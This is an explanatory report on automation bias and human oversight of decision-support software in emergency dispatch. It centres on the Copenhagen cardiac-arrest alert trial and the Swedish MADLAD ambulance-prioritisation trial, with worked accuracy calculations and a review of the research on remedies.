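Simple arithmetic shows when advice helps. Let q be the share of cases in which the advice is right, a the chance that the person accepts right advice, and r the chance that she replaces wrong advice with the right answer. Then

team accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·r

For example, a dispatcher might be right 80% of the time alone. With the software, she accepts right advice 95% of the time (a = 0.95) and corrects wrong advice 30% of the time (r = 0.3). If the software is right in 90% of cases, the team's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885, which is better than her own 0.8. If it is right in only half of cases, the team's accuracy is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.625, and she would do better without it. She breaks even when the software is right in about 77% of cases (q ≈ 0.77).

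A system that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time on some kinds of calls, such as those from callers who speak little English. A dispatcher who sees its good overall record is likely to trust it on those calls too. An average q can therefore hide a group of callers for whom the software does harm.

The formula also implies that oversight can lower accuracy. At q = 0.9, the software alone would score 0.9, but the team scores 0.885 because the dispatcher corrects 3 errors in every 100 cases and rejects good advice in 4.5. Skitka's students did about as well as their aid would have done alone. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, if its silences count as errors, and the students scored 88.7. They accepted right advice about 94% of the time and corrected about 47% of the aid's errors.

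Making a dispatcher more suspicious of all the software's advice can lower the team's accuracy, so a useful remedy has to help her tell good advice from bad. Suppose a warning about the software doubles her chance of correcting wrong advice, from 0.3 to 0.6, but lowers her chance of accepting right advice from 0.95 to 0.9. If the advice is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), the team's accuracy falls from 0.885 to 0.87.

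The formula counts every error as equally bad, leaves out the time that checking takes, and treats a and r as fixed even though they depend on workload, experience and how often the software has been wrong recently.

### What the remedies achieve

Training can reduce commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Those who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those with ordinary training. But they still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not significantly reduce omission errors. These limits matter because European law expects people who oversee high-risk AI to be aware of automation bias.

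Three other measures did not significantly reduce either kind of error. Some students were told that they must check every instruction, some saw the word "Verify" beside each one, and some had a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring. The co-pilots also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems, so they were rather like an emergency manager who must watch a screen while doing another job.

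Explanations have not reliably protected people from wrong advice either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image the AI had relied on did not significantly help. In the Ohio State experiment, participants followed the software's prediction even when it highlighted patient data that contradicted the prediction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

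The effect of confidence labels depends on who reads them. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public changed theirs about equally often for both. These labels described the adviser's general record, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a display that gives a separate confidence score for each call.

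Designers can also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tried this with half of their clinicians, who instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. Accuracy on the affected conditions was 55%, compared with 50% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions and 62% when they worked without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal level, but clinicians still failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. In dispatch, the equivalent mistake would be undertriage. The experiment also favored the method, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, whereas a working system would have to estimate which ones were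 wrong.

Another option is to show people the relevant information without a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this with care providers in time-critical medical events. Providers made better decisions with both information and recommendations than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. Information alone produced no significant improvement, but its results also did not differ significantly from those of the combined support, so the experiment does not show which is better.

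Asking people to decide before they see the advice looks promising. The pathology experts and Kahn's participants all decided first, and few switched to wrong answers, while many of Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong suggestions. But the tasks were very different, and neither the pathology experiment nor Kahn's compared people who decided first with people who saw the advice immediately. Deciding first would also use up the time that a fast cardiac arrest alert saves, so it would be better suited to less urgent decisions, such as how to order patients who are already waiting.

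Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some professional pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who personally felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy did reduce the bias. The effect may depend on what people are accountable for. A dispatcher who must answer for the accuracy of all her decisions, and not just for overruling the software, has a reason to check it.

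### From students to dispatchers

Much of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 experiments, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little incentive to check the advice. Three of the nine gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker bias. The four experiments that found no bias also used experts on familiar tasks.

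This is a good reason not to apply the students' error rates to dispatchers, but it does not show that professionals are safe. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists were doing their normal work and still misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

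Experiments also contain far more wrong advice than a good system would produce. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, and half of the recommendations in the sabotaged version of the Pakistani trial contained errors. Participants who notice several mistakes in an hour may become more careful than a dispatcher who sees one a month, so experiments could understate how often dispatchers would follow wrong advice. They could also overstate it, because participants may be less careful with written cases, where a wrong decision harms nobody. The trials in Copenhagen and Sweden measured working dispatchers' compliance with live software, but neither included deliberate errors to test whether dispatchers would catch them.

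Researchers have recently studied omission errors less than commission errors. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omission errors because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. This is a serious gap for dispatch centres that rely on alerts.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued from evidence of this kind that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. In his view, the policies therefore do harm by legitimising flawed software. An agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

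In the model above, a dispatcher who corrects 30% of the software's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its good advice makes a 90% accurate system slightly less accurate. Yet her approval may be the main reason officials consider the system safe enough to use.

Defenders of oversight can reply that an agency can measure how well it works by planting errors in a simulation and counting how many its own dispatchers catch. If the result is poor, the agency can change the training, screens or staffing. Morey, Rayo and Woods argue for testing people and software together on good, mediocre and poor advice before deployment. *From model failure to system harm* gives some idea of what to change, citing work that says overseers need knowledge, mental space, authority and real opportunities to intervene. Skitka's second experiment also shows that training can reduce at least one part of the problem.

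Green's proposal leaves room for such tests. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before it begins. The disagreement is over what to do when the evidence is missing or disappointing. Green would have the agency hold off, while many agencies would rather go ahead and improve oversight as they learn. Going ahead is easier to defend if working without the software also leads to deaths, as it may have in London in 1994. But an agency that does so has to keep measuring how many errors its staff catch, and be willing to withdraw the software if they catch too few.

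## The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts

Copenhagen's emergency medical service is one of the few to have tested a model on past calls and then run a randomised trial with its own dispatchers. The model's alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests and did not make it quicker.

The project began with a 2016 meeting between the service and Corti, a new Danish software company. The service had just studied 1,300 calls about cardiac arrests to learn how the ones its staff missed differed from the others, and Corti had speech-recognition software that could find patterns in calls. The region had about 1,300 arrests a year, according to Den Præhospitale Virksomhed's *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a set of slides from the service. Callers recognised about 30% of these and staff recognised about 73%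 of the rest, which left more than 200 a year that nobody recognised until the ambulance arrived.

The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an ethics assessment of the Copenhagen system.

### Results on past calls

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the model on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers who took the calls. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 97.3% against the dispatchers' 98.8%. Of its alerts, 20.9% were correct,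 compared with 33.0% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

The researchers had trained and tested the model on calls to one centre in one year, so the study could not show whether the model's accuracy would last.

VentureBeat's *Corti's heart attack detection AI can now deploy on the edge* reported that the model was 93% accurate on the 2014 calls, against 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster. An emergency service that relied on those figures would have expected nearly twice the gain in recognition that the published study found, and three times the saving in time.

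### How the alerts worked

The software used a speech-recognition model to transcribe the call and a classifier to estimate from the transcript the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. The classifier updated its estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. The probability rose if the caller said that the patient was unconscious, and rose again if the caller then mentioned blue lips. If it crossed a threshold that the researchers had set in advance, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The software never displayed a message that an arrest was unlikely.

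The classifier used only words. People whose hearts have just stopped often gasp for a while, which is a strong sign of cardiac arrest, and an earlier version of the software was designed to detect such sounds. But passing buses and chairs scraping on the floor sounded similar and set off many false alarms, so the developers made the software disregard background noise. Dispatchers can therefore hear gasping that the model doesn't detect.

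In Copenhagen, the same person answers the medical call and sends the ambulance. The service had about 65 dispatchers, all nurses or paramedics with six weeks of extra training. Each dealt with only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year. Before the trial, the lead researcher explained the software to them at four staff meetings. For the first month, the software showed every alert so that most dispatchers would see one before the experiment began.

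Accounts differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do when an alert appeared. In their report of the trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) write that dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they heeded it they were to send an ambulance and a physician's car immediately. Zicari and colleagues write that dispatchers were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Under the second instruction, dispatchers would check the alert before acting on it, which takes time.

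### The trial

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The service received 226,130 calls, but the model processed only 169,049 of them. It missed the other 25% because its servers were too small for the load and were often down. The outages were spread evenly across times of day, dispatchers and types of call, so they probably did not bias the results, and the researchers extended the trial to compensate. Outages would be more worrying in everyday use, because dispatchers could not tell whether the model was running unless an alert appeared. The lack of an alert could mean either that the model had found no sign of an arrest or that it was not working.

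The model flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial. A computer randomly assigned each eligible call to one of two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 calls. In the other 2,661, the software recorded the alert but did not show it to dispatchers.

The researchers then looked up the patients in the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. They removed 4,283 calls in which the registry did not confirm an arrest, and another 305 for reasons such as repeat calls about the same patient or callers who had started resuscitation before they rang. This left 654 confirmed arrests. Removing cases after randomisation can make the two groups less alike, but most of these reasons were unrelated to whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

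| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time until the model flagged the call | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Mean time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time until those instructions began | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

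Neither the 2.6-percentage-point difference in recognition (P = .15) nor any other difference was statistically significant. Dispatchers in both groups recognised more than 90% of the arrests but began resuscitation instructions in fewer than two-thirds of the calls. Better recognition alone would therefore not ensure that every caller got instructions.

The trial did not measure survival, although the service's 2017 slides had listed it among the questions to answer. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that measuring survival would have taken several centres or about eight years.

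Because the software recorded hidden alerts as well as visible ones, the researchers could also measure the model's accuracy on live calls, as in a silent trial. Its sensitivity was 85.0% and its specificity 97.4%, almost the same as on the 2014 recordings, and nobody had retrained it in between. The retrospective results were therefore a very good guide to the model's live accuracy, but they could not show how little the alerts would affect the dispatchers.

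The dispatchers themselves recognised 77.5% of all arrests during the trial, up from 72.5% in 2014. This cut the model's lead over them from 11.6 percentage points to 7.5.

### Why most alerts were wrong

Of the 169,049 calls that the model processed, 1,110 concerned cardiac arrests that began before any ambulance crew was present. The other 167,939 did not. The numbers of correct and false alerts follow from the model's sensitivity and specificity:

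True alerts = 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 943

False alerts = (1 − 0.974) × 167,939 ≈ 4,370

Positive predictive value = 943 / (943 + 4,370) ≈ 18%

Because arrests are so rare, the model's false alerts outnumbered its true ones by more than four to one. The dispatchers' specificity was only 2.2 percentage points higher (99.6% versus 97.4%), but they had about 670 false suspicions, compared with about 4,370 for the model, and 55.8% of their suspicions were correct.

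Blomberg and colleagues estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, including the hidden ones. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, 22 in the group that saw the alerts and 32 in the group that did not. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who did not need one, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

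The increase is much smaller than one might expect from 4,283 false alerts, because dispatchers had already sent a full response in nearly two-thirds of those calls. Many of these patients were presumably very ill with something else. Even so, following every alert would have required about 28 extra emergency responses for each additional arrest recognised. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances and physicians' cars are free, because an extra response on a busy night could delay help for another patient. The estimate does not account for such delays.

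### Why the alerts made so little difference

The trial could not have found the improvement it was designed to detect. Its designers calculated that they would need 712 arrests to detect a gain of 10 percentage points in recognition, based on the model's lead over dispatchers in the retrospective study. That study covered all arrests, but the trial covered only those the model had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of these. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points.

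Dispatchers recognised a much larger share of flagged arrests than of arrests in general because the calls that were easy for the model tended to be easy for dispatchers too. The dispatchers recognised 77.5% of the 1,110 arrests, or about 860. In the trial they recognised about 92% of flagged arrests, and 92% of the 943 arrests that the model flagged is about 865. By this rough estimate, the flagged calls account for practically all the arrests that dispatchers recognised. The exclusions make the calculation imprecise, but it fits what the researchers told Zicari and colleagues, that the humans and the software missed the same patients and the software missed fewer of them.

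This is not surprising, since both relied on what the caller said. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 62 studies and found that the most common obstacle for dispatchers was working out whether the patient was breathing normally. Callers describe dying gasps as snoring or weak breathing, and both callers and dispatchers often mistake them for normal breathing. A transcript containing the words "he's breathing" can mislead a model as easily as a person.

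The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. An approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from 1.6 percentage points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better, so the alerts may have had no effect or may have prevented most of the misses they could have prevented. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points would have required about 1,700 arrests in each group, or around seven years at this trial's pace.

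None of this explains why dispatchers were no quicker with the alert. On average, the model flagged a call about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, so the alert could have saved time in many calls, including those in which the dispatcher would have recognised the arrest anyway. Dispatchers took 20 seconds to recognise the arrest after a visible alert, and 22 seconds from the moment the alert would have appeared when it was hidden. The trial could have missed a saving of ten seconds or so, but would probably have detected a saving of the full 20 seconds.

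Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers were not complying with the alerts. The unchanged times support this, as do the 22 arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise despite a correct alert on the screen. But if dispatchers were instructed to ask again about consciousness and breathing, even one who took the alert seriously might have needed 20 seconds to get the answers. The published report gives no overall compliance rate that would resolve this question.

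If dispatchers did ignore the alerts, the false alarms are an obvious reason. The 2,581 visible alerts come to about 40 for each of the 65 dispatchers over 16 months, or two or three a month, and about seven of the 40 were correct. At that rate, it is more likely that dispatchers had learned from experience that most alerts were wrong, or had seen too few to form a habit of responding, than that the sheer number of false alarms wore them down, as is often said to happen.

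Zicari and colleagues suggest other reasons, none of which they tested. Dispatchers may have thought the software was meant to expose their failures. They may have missed the alert, which might have needed a sound, or distrusted it because nothing on the screen explained it.

Alerts may also have come too late to be useful. If an alert appears just after the caller has said that her husband is unconscious and turning blue, the dispatcher has heard the same words and is probably about to reach the same conclusion. In the retrospective study, the model often recognised the arrest only slightly before the dispatcher did, but in some calls it was minutes ahead. Late alerts could therefore plausibly explain many of the calls in which nothing changed, but they are a poor explanation for the 22 arrests that dispatchers never recognised.

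The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction. They may have learned from the visible alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would make the alerts look less useful than they were. But dispatchers who had come to expect alerts might also have become less attentive when none appeared, not knowing that the software was hiding one, which would make the alerts look more useful than they were.

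The trial also provides no evidence about the 15% of arrests that the model missed, because it included only flagged calls. If automation bias made dispatchers less watchful in calls without an alert, the harm would have fallen on those patients. A trial could test for this by switching the whole system on and off at random, by shift for example, and comparing the share of all arrests that dispatchers recognised. It would need more arrests than the Copenhagen trial, because the software could improve recognition only in the calls it flagged.

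The low power and the lack of room for improvement are enough to explain why the difference in recognition was not significant, but they don't explain the unchanged times. Those suggest that most dispatchers acted much as they would have without the alert. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have taught dispatchers more about the software, and called for a more specific model, which could miss more arrests. More training might speed up responses to alerts, including false ones unless dispatchers learned to tell them apart.

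### The ethics assessment

Zicari and colleagues, a team that included philosophers, lawyers, doctors and computer scientists, assessed the system against the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. They kept Corti out of the process to avoid a conflict of interest, but the assessment was not fully independent. They describe it as a self-assessment carried out jointly with the people responsible for the project, and two of the trial's authors, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen, also co-wrote the assessment. The team could not examine the model, which belonged to Corti, but reproduced the trial's results from an anonymised dataset.

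Zicari and colleagues' most concrete concern was unequal performance. The model was trained only on Danish calls, and it missed more arrests when callers spoke another language or a heavy dialect. Some dispatchers also speak English or German, so they may well judge these calls better than the model. The model also missed more arrests when the caller was not beside the patient. Zicari's group recommended either training the model on a more representative set of calls or warning dispatchers when a call was unlike its training data.

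They also recommended showing dispatchers which words had contributed to an alert. This could help if dispatchers trust the model too little. But in several of the experiments described earlier, explanations did not stop people from following wrong advice, so the display might make dispatchers more likely to act on false alerts as well as true ones.

Zicari and colleagues argue that letting dispatchers ignore alerts can be expected to lead to more deaths than obliging them to follow alerts, because the model is more sensitive than the dispatchers. The trial's figures give this argument some support, since dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests if they had followed every alert. They would not lose the arrests that only they recognised, because they could still act on their own suspicions when no alert appeared.

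The 1,519 extra emergency responses, and any harm they did to other patients, weigh against this. Unneeded chest compressions are a smaller concern because a patient whose heart is beating will usually react, although prolonged compressions can break ribs. A strict rule would also require the service to follow the model in the calls where it performs worst. A service could require dispatchers to send an ambulance after every alert but let them decide whether to begin resuscitation instructions, though the trial did not test such a rule.

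Because the choice is left to dispatchers, one who ignores a correct alert has to justify her decision. Yet Zicari and colleagues found that dispatchers had no clear criteria for when to rely on the software and could not see how it had reached its conclusion. They also noted that ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they had found, so a dispatcher who dismissed an alert might never learn whether she had been right.

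The system had no CE mark, the label showing that a product meets European safety requirements. Zicari and colleagues advised the service to ask the authorities whether it needed one as a medical device.

### From the trial to permanent use

The service put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, after the trial had ended but before its results were published in January 2021. Later that year, Region Hovedstaden's *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of the regional government's AI projects, described the system as permanent decision support. *Capital Region of Denmark using AI to improve patient care*, an undated page from the supplier, Corti, also says the service uses the company's assistant. There seems to be no more recent official confirmation, so it is unclear whether Copenhagen's dispatchers still see the alerts in 2026.

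The catalogue's entry on the system is headlined, in Danish, "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". In it Freddy Lippert, then head of the service and one of the trial's authors, says the software makes it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. That figure is for the model by itself. The entry mentions that journals had published the results, but not that the alerts had not significantly increased the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised. Nobody had measured whether more patients survived.

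There was still a reasonable case for keeping the system. The trial found no sign that visible alerts worsened recognition, and they may have modestly improved it.

No second trial has settled the question. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found only one randomised trial of any method for helping dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest, the Copenhagen trial. EMS1 reports that Corti began testing its software on calls in Seattle before the pandemic.

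### Stroke calls

Researchers in Copenhagen then turned to stroke, which dispatchers also often miss and which also needs fast treatment. In *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching*, Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues (2022) estimated how much speech-recognition software might help. They assumed that such software can increase recognition of cardiac arrest by 16%, the relative difference between the model's 84.1% and the dispatchers' 72.5% in the retrospective study. Using this figure implies that dispatchers with the software would do as well as the software alone, although the trial had found no such improvement the year before.

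Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for Corti, later evaluated a stroke model in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*. On calls from 2021, the model recognised 63% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for the call handlers, and 24.9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 17.1% of theirs, according to NeuroNews International's *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke*. The cardiac arrest model had found more cases than the dispatchers but was wrong more often when it raised an alarm, while the stroke model did better on both counts. Call handlers might therefore have more reason to trust its alerts.

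But these are again results on past calls. Medical Device Network reported at the time that the researchers hoped to test the model in a real setting soon, but no live trial of it appears to have been published since.

Copenhagen's work on stroke during live calls has used video instead. Since 2019, dispatchers have been able to add live video from a bystander's phone to a call. In *LiVE-STROKE*, Rischel, Iversen and colleagues studied how dispatchers used this video to examine patients with a possible stroke. According to *LiVE-STROKE*, dispatchers recognise 64% of strokes on the emergency line but only 25% on the helpline for less urgent problems outside office hours.

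Unlike the cardiac arrest alerts, video shows dispatchers things the caller has not said. *Pre-Hospital Stroke Care beyond the MSU* describes an earlier Copenhagen study by Linderoth and colleagues, in which dispatchers changed their assessment of the patient's condition in 51.1% of cases after seeing video. This shows that dispatchers took the video into account, but not how many of their new assessments were correct.

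## The Swedish trial of ambulance prioritisation

In the other randomised trial, called MADLAD, Swedish researchers tested software that advises dispatchers which patient should get the next free ambulance when several are waiting (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*). Dispatchers followed its advice about four times in five. With the software, they sent the ambulance to the sickest patient somewhat more often, but the improvement was only just statistically significant.

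### One ambulance and several patients

The trial ran in the region of Uppsala from February 2021 to December 2024, and also in Västmanland for the last six months. The two regions together have about 499,000 residents and 32 ambulances at peak hours. In each region's dispatch centre, two or three nurses answer calls and one ambulance dispatcher sends the vehicles. The nurse works through a set of questions in a rule-based program and gives the patient a priority. Priority 1 patients get an ambulance with lights and sirens, priority 2 patients get one without, and the rest are referred to other kinds of care.

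The centres usually hold an ambulance in reserve for priority 1 calls, so when vehicles run short, the patients who wait are mostly priority 2. Those in the trial had a median age of 77 and waited a median of 45 minutes before an ambulance set out. When an ambulance becomes free, the dispatcher may have to choose between, for example, an 80-year-old with a fever and a 75-year-old who has become confused. The nurses have already judged both fairly low risk, so the priority level is little help in choosing between them.

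### The 2019 study

In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier model on the records of 38,203 Uppsala patients. They trained it on calls from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on calls from 2018. They measured its performance with the concordance index, which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a patient who had a given outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

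| Outcome | Nurses' priority | Model using call data | Early warning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to hospital | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Intensive care or death in hospital | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The last column shows the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which runs from 0 to 21 and rises as vital signs such as pulse, breathing and temperature become more abnormal. It has an advantage over the other two because it uses vital signs, which ambulance crews can measure but a nurse on the telephone cannot.

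Spangler and colleagues tested the model retrospectively on 2018 records, which came from the same site as the earlier ones. They called these records a prospective test set because they had settled their methods before extracting them, but the model did not run during the calls. It did about as well on the 2018 records as on the earlier ones.

The study also found a problem with the outcomes the model predicted. If the model alone had set the priorities, the share of top-priority patients who went on to need intensive care or died in hospital would have risen from 14.6% to 22.2%, and the share in the lowest priority would have fallen from 4.4% to 1.0%. But the share of lowest-priority patients who needed an intervention by the ambulance crew would have risen from 60.5% to 75.0%. A person with a severe allergic reaction, for example, needs an ambulance quickly but may need little hospital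 care afterwards, so a model trained only on hospital outcomes would tend to rank that person too low. Spangler and colleagues recommended that staff be able to override the score, and called for a trial, preferably randomised, of its effect on decisions and patients.

The developers had to improve the data before the trial could start. *EMDAI*, a project summary from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded the work, describes how poor data quality delayed clinical use. The centre updated its question program in May 2019, and the developers then had to collect new records. They also reworked the tool after studying how the staff did their jobs.

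### What the model predicted

The trial version estimated the chance of four outcomes, chosen to reflect a patient's need for an ambulance:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The crew's first check finds abnormal airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness | 4 |
| The ambulance takes the patient to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
| The crew gives treatment, such as oxygen or drugs, or alerts the hospital in advance | 1 |
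| The patient is admitted within 72 hours or dies within 30 days | 1 |

The model used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. It had 2,367 inputs. Of these, 861 were answers to the nurses' questions and 1,432 were words or pairs of words that appeared often in the staff's notes. The others included the patient's age and sex and the time of the call. The model did not process the audio, so it could not use anything the nurse heard but did not write down.

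The software combined the four predictions into one risk score. In outline:

Risk score = 4 × P(abnormal first check) + 2 × P(lights and sirens) + P(treatment) + P(admission or death)

Suppose one patient has probabilities of 30%, 5%, 70% and 60%. Her score is 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.6. Another patient has probabilities of 45%, 10%, 60% and 30%, so the score is 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.9. The second patient ranks first despite being half as likely to be admitted or die, because the score gives the most weight to what the crew finds when it arrives.

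### What the dispatcher saw

When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher first considered whether something other than the patients' medical condition should decide who got it. One patient might be much closer to the ambulance, lying outdoors in the cold, or already in the care of health staff. The dispatcher excluded such cases from the trial, along with calls received more than 30 minutes apart.

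For the remaining cases, the dispatcher ticked the patients to compare and pressed a button labelled "predict". The server then randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In one group, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low. The dispatcher could click the mark for more information. In the other group, the software calculated and stored the scores but did not show them.

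In both groups, the dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had assessed the patients, and decided which patient to send the ambulance to. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, staff were "encouraged but not required to comply". A human therefore made the final decision, with advice from nurses who had spoken to the callers and might know things that were not in the notes.

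The advice also came at a more convenient moment than the Copenhagen alerts did, because dispatchers requested it when they had a choice to make. They would notice if the software was down, because pressing the button would produce no result.

### Results

The main measure was whether the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, calculated from the first vital signs the crew recorded. If the patients had equal scores, any choice counted as correct. The analysis covered 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients.

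| | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 660 | 585 |
| Patient with the highest NEWS came first | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Patient the model ranked highest came first | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Average NEWS of the first patient minus that of the others | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch for the first patient | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |

The odds of choosing correctly were 1.28 times as high with the advice as without it (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = .047). The share of correct choices was 5.8 percentage points higher with the advice, or about one more correct choice in every 17 situations.

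Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, which is more than half because of the ties. Dispatchers without advice were only 6.8 points better than chance, and dispatchers with it were 12.6 points better. Spangler and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have been low in both groups because it is hard to tell over the telephone which of two fairly stable patients is sicker, or because NEWS is an imperfect measure of who needs an ambulance.

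The researchers also compared patients on the four outcomes the model had been trained to predict. In Uppsala, the only region with complete hospital data, the patient with the worst combined outcome came first in 69.6% of situations with the advice and 63.0% without it, a similar improvement. The gap in NEWS between the first patient and the others was larger with the advice, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .086).

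Dispatchers also decided faster with the advice, by a median of 106 seconds. This could be a real benefit, since the first patient's median wait was three minutes shorter. But the researchers had not planned to analyse speed. Dispatchers who saw a marked patient may have spent less time talking to the nurses, and if so, some of the time saved came from weaker oversight. The trial did not measure how long those conversations lasted or what the nurses said. It also did not show whether the new order improved anyone's recovery or survival.

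### When dispatchers overruled the model

The advice influenced dispatchers, who chose the patient the model recommended in 54.0% of situations when they could not see the recommendation and in 80.9% when they could. In Copenhagen, by contrast, the alerts had made no significant difference to what dispatchers did.

In the remaining 19.1% of situations, they overruled the model. Spangler and colleagues estimated what would have happened if they had always followed it, and found that the sickest patient would have come first in 72.2% of situations instead of 68.3%. Since the two figures can differ only because of the situations in which dispatchers chose someone else, it is possible to work out the cost of an override:

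Accuracy lost across all situations = 72.2 − 68.3 = 3.9 points

Accuracy lost where dispatchers overruled the model = 3.9 / 0.191 ≈ 20 points

Dispatchers overruled the model in about 126 of the 660 situations, and following it would have put the sickest patient first in about 26 more of them.

The same figures limit how many of the model's mistakes the dispatchers can have corrected. The model was wrong in 27.8% of situations. Dispatchers changed its choice from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, by 3.9 percentage points, and the two kinds of change together cannot exceed the 19.1% of situations in which they overruled it. So they corrected the model in at most 7.6% of situations, or about 27% of its mistakes. By this estimate, the dispatchers did worse than the model would have done alone, as in the earlier worked example of team accuracy.

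The 20-point estimate is uncertain and may be too large. The analysis was post hoc, meaning the researchers thought of it after planning the trial. With only about 126 overrides, chance alone could move the estimate by as much as 17 points in either direction. Judging overrides by vital signs may also have made them look worse than they were. When a dispatcher overruled the model, the patient the model had prioritised waited longer for a crew to measure their vital signs. If that patient got worse in the meantime, the override would look like a mistake even if it was reasonable at the time.

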